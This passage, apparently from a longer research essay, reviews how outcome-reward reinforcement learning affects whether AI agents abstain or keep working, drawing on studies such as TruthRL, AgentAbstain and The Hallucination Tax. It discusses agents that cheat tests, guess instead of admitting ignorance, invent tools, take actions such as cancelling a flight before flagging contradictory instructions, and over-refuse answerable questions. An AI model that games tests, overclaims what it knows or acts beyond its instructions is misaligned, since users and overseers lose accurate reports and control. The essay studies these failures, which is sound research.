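In a control run that tested the opposite pressure, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, leaving mostly questions on which answering earned a reward. A model with 7 billion parameters had been answering 51% of a separate set of answerable questions. Ten training steps later it was answering 93% of them, and soon after that nearly all. The gradient predicts this effect, but this was a single run. The figures also cover only questions that the model could answer, so they don't show whether it stopped abstaining on the hard ones too.

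### TruthRL

The most direct test of premise 4 is to change only the reward for abstaining. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for factual questions in *TruthRL*. They used GRPO to train models on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and had another language model judge whether each response was correct, wrong or an abstention such as "I don't know".

They compared two rewards. The binary reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The ternary reward is the same except that it gives 0 for an abstention, as in the scheme of Guan and colleagues. In the binary scheme, using −1 instead of 0 for failure leaves the advantages the same as in the example with eight rollouts, because GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the spread.

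Most of the experiments used two open models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows how often each model abstained on CRAG, calculated by subtracting the paper's correct and wrong answer rates from 100%.

| Model and setting | Before training | After binary reward | After ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 7.7% | 0.2% | 24.0% |
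| Llama, without documents | 15.4% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| Qwen, with documents | 12.6% | 1.0% | 32.3% |
| Qwen, without documents | 21.3% | 0.2% | 66.4% |

Under the binary reward, abstention fell to nearly zero early in training. It also nearly disappeared on question sets that the models had not trained on. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, abstention by Llama with documents fell from 14.5% of questions to 0.2%. Since the two versions of each model differ only in their reward, these results are good evidence that group-relative training teaches models not to abstain when the reward favors answering, at least for single answers.

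The ternary reward scores abstentions higher than wrong answers, while the binary reward scores them the same. Suppose one of eight responses is correct, three are abstentions and four are wrong. Under the binary reward, each abstention has an advantage of −0.38, so training makes abstaining less likely. Under the ternary reward, the average reward is −0.375, and the advantages are about 1.98 for the correct answer, 0.54 for each abstention and −0.90 for each wrong answer, so training makes abstaining more likely. If no response is correct, the binary reward gives all eight an advantage of zero, while the ternary reward still gives abstentions a higher advantage than wrong answers, so the model learns to abstain on questions it can't answer.

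Wei and colleagues tracked these cases separately. During training, the share of abstentions rose in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups with abstentions and at least one correct answer. They describe the latter groups as penalizing abstention, but as the example shows, an abstention in such a group still scores above average whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

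Abstaining more meant answering slightly fewer questions correctly. With documents, Llama answered 60.3% of the CRAG questions correctly and 39.5% wrongly after training with the binary reward, compared with 56.6% correctly and 19.4% wrongly after training with the ternary reward. The two models differed most on a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly. The ternary model abstained on 84.5% of these and answered the rest wrongly, while the binary model answered nearly all of them wrongly. Questions with no correct responses produce no advantages under the binary reward, so if training taught the binary model to guess on such questions, it must have done so through other questions that the model sometimes got right.

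Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping a wrong answer at −1. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, Llama abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, respectively. Even at −0.5, it abstained twice as often as before training, because a wrong answer was penalized more. This supports the earlier reading of premise 1, that the effect of the reward for stopping depends on how it compares with the reward for failing.

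### From single answers to search agents

A model that answers questions is an imperfect stand-in for an agent that works through a long task. In both cases, giving up scores the same as failing, and the algorithm compares responses in the same way. But a model that doesn't abstain ends the run by giving an answer, while an agent that doesn't stop keeps working. *TruthRL* therefore measures whether a model will guess when it doesn't know, not whether it will keep trying when it should stop.

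An agent also decides whether to stop many times in each rollout. With a 1% chance of stopping at each of 100 steps, it would stop before the end in 63% of its rollouts. Even a weak tendency to stop can therefore give the algorithm plenty of stopped rollouts to compare with successful ones.

Length can also matter because the GRPO formula that Wei and colleagues use averages each response's update over its tokens. This has little effect when all the responses are short. But if an agent stops after 1,000 tokens and another of its rollouts runs out of budget after 100,000, both with the same score and an advantage of −0.38, each token in the stopped rollout gets a hundred times the weight of a token in the truncated one. The decision to stop then loses more probability than any single decision in the truncated rollout.

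Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *To Answer or to Abstain*. They trained an agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that can search Wikipedia for up to 20 turns before answering or reporting that it doesn't have enough information. They used GRPO with groups of 16 and tracked how often the agent refused to answer across 90 training steps.

The reward for giving up also shapes how a multi-step agent behaves. When refusing earned the same zero as a wrong answer, the agent trained from scratch refused 1.7% of questions, and one that had first learned by imitation refused 1.2%. When Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded refusals based on how hard each question was for the model, the refusal rate stabilized within 20 to 30 training steps. At their preferred setting, the agent trained from scratch refused 24.6% of questions and the one that began with imitation refused 19.2%.

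The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a pass/fail score, though. The agent's advantage combined correctness with a score for citing the right documents, and the citation score had the greater weight. A refusal that cites nothing would probably get a low citation score, so that score may also have discouraged refusals. Zhang and colleagues also removed questions that the model always or never answered correctly in a trial run. They measured how the agent ended its searches, but not whether it kept searching after it had become futile. Testing that would require tracking how often an agent stops as it trains on long tasks such as fixing software.

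### An agent with little stopping to unlearn

If an agent almost never stops before training, there is almost no stopping for training to remove. In a group with no stopped rollouts, the total advantage of stopped rollouts is zero, however many of the others succeed. An agent that stops in one rollout out of 1,000 produces a stop in only 0.8% of groups of eight. If that agent is still persistent after training, reinforcement learning against stopping is a poor explanation for its persistence.

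Training an agent to imitate successful rollouts gives it no examples of stopping, and may remove the habit before any reward is involved. For the search agent that began with imitation, Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 successful searches by a larger model. After that step alone, before reinforcement learning, the agent refused 0.0% of questions, so the later 1.2% was a small increase. Wei and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained Llama to imitate correct answers without any reinforcement learning. Its abstention rate on CRAG with documents fell from 7.7% to zero.

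The starting point also affected what the search agent could learn later. Zhang and colleagues replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the training questions with unanswerable ones. The agent trained from scratch then refused 6.0%, 29.3% and 52.2% of test questions, respectively, presumably because refusing an unanswerable question counted as correct. The agent that began with imitation refused only 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.8%.

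After imitation, however, the agent could still refuse. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a fixed reward of 0.2 for refusing any question, its refusal rate rose to 23.9%. It must have refused a few times during training for the algorithm to have something to reinforce. A behaviour whose rate rounds to zero in testing can still occur often enough for a large, widely available reward to reinforce it, and the same would be true of a strong push in the other direction.

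The arithmetic puzzles of Guan and colleagues left open which training step removed the model's refusals. Measuring the same model before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning would show this. In *TruthRL*, the models abstained on 7.7% to 21.3% of CRAG questions before training with the binary reward, which clearly removed some of these abstentions. The search agent that began with imitation had no measurable refusals for the reward to remove.

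Reinforcement learning could still make such an agent more persistent, even if it never reports that it can't solve a task. Suppose seven of eight rollouts submit a wrong fix early and the eighth keeps testing until it finds the right one. The early submissions each get an advantage of −0.38 and the long rollout gets 2.65, so training reinforces further work over early submission. An agent trained on many such groups would learn to work for longer.

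## Sparse rewards and long rollouts

Training discourages stopping in proportion to *p*, the chance that the agent eventually solves the task if it continues. Longer rollouts raise *p* because they allow more attempts. Sparse rewards arrive only at the end of a rollout and only on success, so they don't identify which work was fruitless, and they give failed attempts credit for a later success.

### Credit for failed attempts

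Under an outcome reward, an agent's score stays at zero while it works. If one agent traces the date bug to a single line, another runs the same command forty times, and neither finishes, both end with the same score. *TRCA* (2026) notes that final outcomes alone can't rank failed rollouts, which can differ in what happened along the way. It proposes adding a score for individual steps. Without something like that, training never penalizes an agent specifically for continuing without making progress.

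Suppose the agent tries three fixes that fail and a fourth that works, while the other seven rollouts in its group fail. The whole successful rollout gets an advantage of 2.65, so training makes all four fixes more likely, along with the three decisions to try again. The rollout would have scored no higher if the first fix had worked.

In *Learning to Correct*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) calculate the average credit for a failed attempt. Their model gets a fixed number of attempts at each problem. A program checks each answer, and the model receives the result after each attempt. The rollout scores 1 if any attempt succeeds. Before the algorithm subtracts the group's average, a successful attempt gets a credit of 1, and a failed attempt gets, on average, a credit equal to the chance that a later one will succeed. For example, if the model still has a 40% chance of recovering, the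 failed attempt gets 0.4 on average.

This credit is justified. If the aim is to solve the problem within the allowed attempts, a failure with a 40% chance of recovery is worth 0.4, and stopping there would be worth 0. But the credit is noisy, because in any single rollout the failed attempts get either full credit or none. Ildiz and colleagues prove that scoring each attempt separately, using the chance of recovery, gives the same gradient on average with less noise.

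Retries also make it less important to succeed the first time. If a second attempt would work half the time, a success on the first adds only 0.5 to the expected score, because the model would have solved half of those problems anyway. Ildiz and colleagues therefore weight each success by the estimated chance that every later attempt would have failed. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this method solved more problems within two attempts than either whole-rollout credit or an unweighted version. The unweighted version, which favours early attempts, used the fewest attempts per problem. All three used the same pass/fail checks, so changing how credit was assigned was enough to change how often the model needed to retry.

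In *ReAPO*, Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues (2026) instead aim to minimize the number of failed attempts before the first success. Suppose that, of eight rollouts with up to two attempts each, two succeed on the first attempt, two succeed on the second and four fail both. With whole-rollout credit, the failed first attempt in each rollout that later succeeds gets an advantage of +1. ReAPO compares all 14 attempts with one another. Four are correct, so each correct attempt gets about 1.58 and each failed one about −0.63, even if the next attempt succeeded.

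ReAPO raised the average first-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-4B on seven maths and science benchmarks to 31.0%, compared with 28.8% for GRPO. On a smaller model, it also beat a version in which failed attempts shared the credit for a later success. But in both this work and Ildiz and colleagues', the software automatically starts another attempt after a failure and the model can't decline it, so neither experiment measures whether the model would decide to stop.

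### Tasks that the agent usually fails

Group-relative training learns from a task's outcomes only if some rollouts succeed and others fail. If each rollout succeeds with probability *P*, a group of *n* contains both with probability

1 − *Pⁿ* − (1 − *P*)*ⁿ*.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which presents a method for training agents on long tasks, uses this formula to choose the group size. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, 34% of groups of eight are informative, compared with 81% of groups of 32.

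Many developers discard the uninformative groups. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and two universities, does this through dynamic sampling. The algorithm samples 16 responses to each maths problem, drops every problem on which all the responses were right or all were wrong, and keeps sampling new problems until the batch is full. When the team added dynamic sampling to their other changes, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42% to 50%.

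Under a pass/fail score, a group of rollouts that all fail has zero advantages, so dropping it removes no training signal that would have encouraged the agent to stop. But the filter replaces that group with one in which a rollout may have succeeded by persisting.

If an agent solves a task in 2% of its rollouts, only 28% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a success, and the average success rate within those groups is 7.2%. An impossible task never produces a success, so none of its groups reach the batch.

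By dropping impossible tasks, the filter also removes the small pull back toward stopping that a KL penalty can exert on those tasks. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a test with 190 maths problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 tries. The advantages vanished on these problems, and the KL penalty dominated the update. DAPO has no KL penalty, so it lacks this pull even without the filter.

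Methods have since diversified, mostly to save computing time. DAPO discards groups after their rollouts finish. According to *Selective Rollout* (2026), GRESO predicts beforehand which tasks will be uninformative, while Selective Rollout itself ends rollouts partway through. When it does, the training system decides to quit, so the agent gets no practice in making that decision. The filter in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) skips only tasks that every recent rollout solved.

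Other methods try to learn from failed groups. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes one, DAVID-GRPO, which takes the best failed search, cuts it off after the last step that found valid evidence, and samples new continuations from there. This gives the agent more chances to succeed, but doesn't reward it for recognizing that the search was hopeless.

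### More attempts make stopping more costly

If each attempt succeeds with probability *h*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *h*)*ᴺ*. The table uses *h* = 2% and compares an agent that never stops with one that has a 1% chance of stopping after each failure.

| Attempts allowed | Success rate, never stopping | Success rate, 1% chance of stopping after each failure |
|---|---|---|
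| 10 | 18.3% | 17.5% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 52.3% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 67.0% |

The same slight tendency to stop lowers the success rate by less than one percentage point when an agent has 10 attempts, but by 31 points when it has 200. An agent that succeeds on its 150th attempt has decided to continue after 149 failures, and whole-rollout credit reinforces every one of those decisions. An agent that stops after 20 failures can't earn the reward for success, even if its next attempt would have worked.

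These figures assume that late attempts are as likely to succeed as early ones. If *h* instead starts at 2% and falls by 37% with each failure, the rate from Adnan and Kuhn's curve for one coding model, the agent would solve 5.2% of tasks with 10 attempts and 5.3% with 200. Long rollouts strengthen the incentive only if late attempts still have a real chance of success.

Context compaction makes even longer rollouts possible. When the agent's history outgrows the context limit, the agent writes a summary to replace most of it, then continues. *RECAP* (2026) explains that recent training methods give a single pass/fail reward to every step, including the summaries. A summary that leaves out failed attempts could remove the evidence that the task is hopeless, and the pass/fail reward would penalize the omission only if it made the rollout less likely to succeed.

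How developers handle truncation can tilt the comparison further. Some exclude truncated rollouts from the update, which is called masking. DAPO's developers tried this because penalizing truncation can punish sound reasoning for its length, and masking raised their AIME score from 30% to 36%. *Video-o3* (2026) applies a similar mask to an agent that searches long videos. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists avoiding the suppression of long-range exploration as one benefit of the mask.

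Video-o3's mask does not exempt an agent that stops honestly. If the mask is applied to the earlier group of eight, the four truncated rollouts no longer count against continuing, but the three stopped ones still count against stopping. If the agent's probability of stopping is three in eight, training pushes against stopping at least 50% more strongly than before. Training then treats stopping as worse than running out of budget, whereas Premise 1 is only that stopping scores no better than other failures.

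DAPO and *Explore More, Drift Less* count every token equally when averaging updates. This removes the extra weight that averaging over each response gives to short, stopped rollouts, and gives long rollouts more influence, whether they succeed or fail. The change therefore doesn't simply favour persistence.

### Rewards for trying again

Some developers reward retries directly. *ReZero* (Dao and Le, 2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B to answer questions about a space mission by searching a small collection of documents. Besides rewards for correct answers, proper formatting and finding the right passage, the model got a bonus for each search after the first, but only if it finished with a complete answer, even if the answer was wrong.

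In the stopping rule, such a bonus makes the cost *c* negative, so another search is worthwhile even if it can't help, as long as the agent still has room to answer. ReZero's accuracy peaked at 46.88%, compared with 25% for the same training without the bonus. But the evaluation used only 32 passages, so if each supplied one question, the difference was 15 correct answers against 8. Both models later fell to 0%, ReZero by step 450 and the other by step 700. The results suggest that a retry bonus can help a model that stops searching too early, but they are weak evidence of how much.

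In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 maths questions and gave it a random number of attempts at each, from one to five. A correct answer on any attempt scored +1, a wrong answer in the right format scored −0.5, and anything else scored −1. They gave no extra reward for retrying. They also did not discount the reward for using more attempts, so that the model could explore freely in the early ones.

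Averaged over five benchmarks, this model solved 45.6% of problems with one attempt and 52.5% with two. A model trained with single attempts improved only from 42.3% to 43.2% when given a second attempt. The second attempt therefore solved about 13% of the problems this model had failed at first, but less than 2% of those the single-attempt model had failed.

As in ReAPO, the software decided when to retry, so the model learned to make better use of another attempt rather than to be more willing to continue. This raises *h* after a failure, which would give an agent that can stop a stronger incentive to continue. Training on retries could therefore reinforce persistence both by rewarding the decision to continue and by making further attempts more likely to succeed.

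### An outcome-only method for long tasks

*Explore More, Drift Less* argues that the usual problem with pass/fail rewards on long tasks is too few rollouts per task. Many developers have instead concluded that these rewards are too sparse and have added partial credit or example solutions. The paper used its method, CANOPY, to train Qwen3-14B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. Each rollout could last 50 turns, and the agent scored 1 only if the final state passed every test. An agent that looped until it hit the turn limit scored 0, like any other failure.

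CANOPY samples 32 rollouts of each task and keeps the hardest tasks in training. A lone success in a group of *n* gets an advantage of √(*n* − 1), which is 2.65 in a group of eight and 5.57 in a group of 32. Larger groups are also more likely to contain at least one success. For an agent that stops half the time and succeeds in 2% of the rollouts it continues, moving from groups of eight to groups of 32 raises the average push against stopping from 0.013 to 0.026, by the same calculation as before.

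The trained agent solved 79.5% of AppWorld's standard test tasks, up from 22.8% before training. Allowing 100 turns at test time raised this to 83.2%. Retraining with groups of eight lowered the score by 16.4 points, although that run also used fewer rollouts overall. Leaving out the hardest tasks lowered the score by 6.0 points, and replacing the pass/fail score with partial credit lowered it by 1.8. Groups with no successes disappeared within about ten training steps, and the hardest tasks kept producing informative groups long after the easier ones had stopped.

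These results show that outcome rewards can teach long, productive work. The experiments measured only success, so it's unknown whether the agent would stop on a task it couldn't solve.

In a second experiment, on software repair, the team changed the reward so that a wrong patch scored 0 and a run with no usable patch scored −0.2, whether it crashed, timed out or ended without a patch. An agent that correctly reported that it couldn't fix a bug would therefore score lower than one that submitted a wrong fix.

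This reward affects even groups with no successes. Suppose three of eight rollouts stop without a patch and five submit wrong patches. Each stopped rollout then gets an advantage of −1.29, and each wrong patch gets +0.77. The rewards for stopping and for a wrong patch differ by only 0.2, compared with a reward of 1 for a working fix, but dividing by the spread makes that difference large when no rollout succeeds. Timeouts get the same penalty as stopping, so the reward encourages the agent to submit something before the deadline rather than keep working forever.

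### Length penalties and step limits

A length penalty can make each additional attempt reduce the reward, which a pass/fail score alone does not do. DAPO applies its penalty only near the length limit. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens are not penalized, and beyond that the penalty rises steadily to 1 at 20,480 tokens.

In that last stretch, another attempt of 500 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.12. DAPO scores a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, a difference of 2, so the attempt raises the expected reward only if its chance of success is above about 6%. Before that stretch, the same attempt carries no penalty.

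Because of dynamic sampling, this penalty can't train the model to stop early on problems that it never solves, though it can discourage long responses on problems that it sometimes solves. DAPO filters groups by accuracy, not by total reward, so it drops any group whose responses are all wrong, even if their lengths differ and the penalty would favour the shorter ones. A filter based on differences in total reward would keep those groups.

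Under a pass/fail score, a step limit doesn't penalize each attempt, but it caps *p* and therefore how strongly training discourages stopping. CANOPY's agent continued to benefit when its limit rose from 50 turns in training to 100 in testing, so training with the lower limit hadn't taught it to finish every task within 50 turns.

### When no rollout succeeds

Training can't reinforce persistence if successes are too rare. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model.

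Step-by-step rewards don't always solve this. Two of the methods that Prakash and Buvanesh tried on their large graphs score a step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success. They estimate that chance by attempting the rest of the task many times from before and after the step. If every attempt fails, both estimates are zero and the step gets no reward.

Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models, which could solve 65% and 85% of the large graphs, to generate the completions for one of these methods. Their completions gave about half or more of the steps non-zero scores. The model being trained still never solved a graph, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models behaved too differently from this model for their scores to be useful.

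This barrier can leave an agent with too little persistence. Suppose a task takes at least 30 steps and an untrained agent has a 20% chance of quitting after each step. Only about 0.12% of its rollouts would last long enough to succeed. Even if all of those succeeded, about 99% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no success, so training would rarely reward the agent for continuing. Easier tasks can help such an agent start learning, as the smaller graphs did, and training can then make it more persistent on harder ones.

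### When an early answer is good enough

Reinforcement learning can also make agents do less. In *PyVision-RL*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe "interaction collapse", in which models that answer questions about images and videos learn to make fewer tool calls and take fewer turns. They attribute it to weak incentives and unstable selection of rollouts during training.

The incentive against ending early may be weak partly because an agent that ends early by answering, rather than by reporting failure, can still be right. If its early answer is correct with probability *a*, the gradient against ending early is proportional to *p* − *a* instead of *p*. For a coding agent that submits unchanged code, *a* is zero because the test still fails. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that Zhao and colleagues started from, already scored 78.5% on V*, a benchmark about finding details in images, so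 tool use can add at most 21.5 points. If a tool call sometimes crashes or uses up the budget, *p* could be lower than *a*, and training would then favour answering immediately.

Zhao and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward for every tool call in a rollout, but only if the final answer was correct. The average number of calls then rose during training, and the V* score reached 88.7%. Useless calls add nothing when the agent gets a question wrong, but when it gets one right, they add as much reward as useful calls. A correct answer after one call scores 1.1 and a correct answer after nine scores 1.9, so if a group contains both, the shorter solution can get a negative advantage. Zhao and colleagues recognized this problem and reduced it by training on the groups whose rewards varied most.

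Outcome rewards therefore tend to produce too little persistence when an early guess is nearly as good as a careful answer, or when the agent quits so early that it almost never succeeds. They tend to produce too much persistence when ending early scores nothing, further attempts carry no penalty, and late attempts succeed often enough for training to sample those successes. Coding tasks with a pass/fail test and a long budget usually meet all three conditions for too much persistence. The resulting persistence is mostly useful on tasks the agent can solve but excessive on tasks it can't, which filtering removes from training.

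## Whether the habit carries over to other tasks

Because of this filtering, most of the impossible tasks an agent meets come after people start using it. Premise 5 is that the agent keeps trying on those tasks too, and this could mean any of three things.

The most modest claim is that the agent persists on new tasks of the kind it trained on. For example, a coding agent trained on thousands of bug reports would keep retrying on bugs it has never seen. To test this, researchers would need to give the model a set of new bugs, including some that nobody could fix, both before and after reinforcement learning, and count how often each version gives up.

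An agent trained on code might also become less likely to give up on a literature search or a travel booking. Testing this requires training an agent in one domain and measuring how often it gives up in another.

The strongest claim is that training creates a general disposition not to stop. Persistence in many domains wouldn't prove this, because stopping may have been useless in all of them. For the claim to hold, the agent would also have to keep going when a person can take the problem back and its instructions allow it to stop. Most of the agents that Chen and colleagues tested rarely used up their budgets under those conditions.

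### The simulated-user argument

In *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, 1a3orn describes how training could produce such a disposition even if developers try to prevent it. An agent that has run out of legitimate ideas for a coding task can tell the user it's stuck or keep working, perhaps by cheating the tests. If the training environment has no user, only continuing to work can earn reward. An agent trained in many environments like this might learn never to stop.

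Developers can add environments that reward giving up. In 1a3orn's examples, a simulated user asks for a bug fix in a repository that doesn't exist, or for changes to a missing file, and a grader rewards the agent for pointing this out. But an agent discovers a missing file almost immediately. If no training task takes, say, 10 million tokens of work to recognize as impossible, the agent can learn that reporting a problem is rewarded only early in a run.

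An agent that learned to report failure on short tasks might at first do so on long ones too. 1a3orn points out that training would then remove this good generalization, because it would not reward the reports on long tasks.

Covering tasks of every length might not be enough, because reporting failure is only one of several reasons to go back to a user. A human engineer might also warn that the change is a bad idea, ask for clarification, or deliver something slightly different from the request and explain why. Developers get their environments from many employees, contractors and data companies, and 1a3orn suspects these sources disagree about which responses deserve a reward. An agent can learn an environment's rules if it recognizes the environment, but otherwise its best option is to carry on with the task.

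Suppose 20% of environments reward the agent for returning to the user, but each accepts only one of four ways of doing so, and the four are equally common. If the agent can't tell the environments apart, any one way of returning is rewarded 5% of the time, so carrying on is better whenever it succeeds more than 5% of the time on average. 1a3orn compares this with training on human ratings, where raters disagreed and models learned to give vague answers that were rewarded at least somewhat reliably.

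1a3orn calls these guesses "speculative and uncertain" and has "no direct evidence" that simulated users are sloppy or inconsistent. The essay's one supporting observation is that some people say models cheat on their tasks constantly, while others say it never happens to them. This would be expected if their work resembled different training environments, but it could also happen if some people gave their agents harder tasks. 1a3orn proposes a better test, in which four to ten people would spend a month or two reading the reward code and transcripts from an unbiased sample of 10% or 20% of the environments, a sample that only the developers could supply.

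The argument about inconsistent users implies that an agent would go back to the user when it recognizes that doing so earns reward and keep trying otherwise, which is a narrower habit than never stopping. The results of Chen and colleagues fit this prediction, since a tool for escalating to a human is a clear sign that someone will read the report.

### Refusals before and after training on maths

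The clearest experiments on whether the habit carries over use questions that need a single answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A correct answer scored 1 and anything else scored 0. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

The researchers tested the models before and after training on three sets of unanswerable questions, such as a word problem with a necessary number removed. Two of the sets were maths, and the third was factual, with questions like where all aliens are located. Refusals fell in every model on all three sets. On one of the maths sets, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the questions before training and 8% after.

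Training on maths also reduced refusals on factual questions, which is evidence that the habit carries over to other domains, at least for single answers. However, a model that pointed out the missing information did not count as refusing unless its final answer was "I don't know", so some of the drop could be a change in wording.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" scored 1. Refusing an answerable problem still scored 0. The table shows how often the models refused unanswerable questions after each kind of training.

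| Model | Maths, ordinary training | Maths, 10% unanswerable | Factual, ordinary training | Factual, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The smallest model hardly changed on maths when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, but its refusal rate rose to about 90% when 30% were. Accuracy usually fell only slightly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped from 90% to 85% on a set of school maths problems and from 57% to 50% on competition problems. Accuracy fell further when half the problems were unanswerable, with Llama's average dropping from 36% to 25%.

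So refusing also carried over from maths to factual questions. A model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also refuse many that have answers, but the tests did not measure this because all their answerable questions were maths problems. Some problems in the training data were also wrongly treated as unanswerable. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and judged about 87% to be properly unanswerable.

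Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Their benchmark, *AbstentionBench*, has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including medical questions with missing details and questions based on false premises or about events after the model's training. Imitating example answers and learning from preferences between answers increased abstention on most kinds of question. The last stage, reinforcement learning on maths and on instructions that a program can check, reduced it.

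Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) got similar results from newer models. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, they compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions answered answerable questions more reliably than they abstained on unanswerable ones, while the ordinary versions did the opposite. This comparison is less controlled than Shi and colleagues', because the two versions of a released model can differ in more than one stage of training.

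Tsvilodub and colleagues also confirmed that rewards can restore abstention. They trained four small reasoning models on a set of questions, about 60% of which were unanswerable. Abstention improved in all four, even when the reward depended only on whether the model correctly answered or abstained. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a related method that also rewards the model for explaining what is missing.

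### Tool use before and after agentic training

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that require tools. The researchers asked it questions that required a particular tool, such as "What is the current time in Park Forest Village?", and withheld that tool. In one test the agent had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator. The agent should have reported that the task was impossible, and the researchers counted how often it invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

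They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in two ways, one that required the model to reason before each action and one that didn't.

| Version of the model | Errors with no tool | Errors with the wrong tool | Reward on new training-type tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

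After training with reasoning, the agent almost never admitted that it couldn't do the task. Its score on a standard test of instruction following fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, so a general decline in that ability doesn't explain the change. Errors also rose when the researchers trained the model only on school maths problems, without tools, so this effect too carried over across domains.

Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to reasoning rather than to reinforcement learning itself. Their best evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. With the wrong tool available, the same model made errors on 36.2% of questions with reasoning off and 56.8% with it on. The comparison in the table is weaker evidence, because the agent trained without reasoning also learned much less of the task. If errors grow with how much an agent has learned from the reward,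 this agent would have made fewer errors for that reason alone.

Inventing a tool is also different from retrying for too long. The agent fails at the first decision, when it should report that it has no way to proceed, so the experiment doesn't measure how many failed attempts it would make before stopping.

A benchmark for coding agents is closer to the training tasks. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues gave five models 200 bug reports that required no change to the code. Testing one model on these reports before and after reinforcement learning would show whether training makes it more likely to change code that it should leave alone, but not whether it stops after repeated failures.

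### AgentAbstain

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces with email, files, payments and other services. The second task in each pair is the same as the first except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a contradiction in the instructions or a tool that fails. The agent should refuse or ask for clarification in the second task.

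A model passes a pair only if it goes ahead with the first task and declines the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that decides at random scores at most 25%. The models' scores ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, they passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined.

AgentAbstain tests whether an agent knows when not to act, which differs from knowing when to stop after repeated failure. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. A model can fail such a task through a single careless action and might still give up quickly when its attempts keep failing.

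The overlap with persistence is greatest in the 97 pairs where the problem appears only after the agent has started work. In 74% of the cases where models failed to decline these tasks, they had already received the relevant tool result but continued.

Some results don't fit a general disposition never to stop. Models did best when a tool was missing or broken, passing 61% of these pairs on average, and worst when pieces of evidence conflicted, passing 28%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 declined every broken-tool task whose working counterpart they had completed. But one error message can reveal that a tool is broken, so these tasks resemble the short ones on which 1a3orn expects agents to report problems. The results don't show what the same models would do after hours of failed attempts.

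Successive Claude models improved at declining tasks by 13 percentage points and Gemini models by 22, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at carrying tasks out and worse at declining them. If training for success always made agents worse at stopping, something else, such as training that rewarded refusals, would have to explain the Claude and Gemini improvements. The benchmark can't show which training produced these differences.

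### Other explanations for persistence

Developers often give an agent standing instructions, and an agent told to keep working until the task is done might persist regardless of what its training rewarded. Instructions do have some effect. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a prompt describing when not to answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, though not much more often on questions they should have answered.

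But instructions can't explain the drop that Shi and colleagues measured, because their prompts invited the models to admit ignorance. Tsvilodub and colleagues went further and told reasoning models to stop reasoning and abstain as soon as possible if information was missing, but the models still did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones.

Imitation is a stronger alternative explanation. People seldom publish the work they gave up on, so the human text used to train a model may contain many solutions reached through persistence and few reports of failure. Tülu 3 became much less likely to abstain on questions with missing context during the stage in which it imitated example answers, before any reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included too few such questions.

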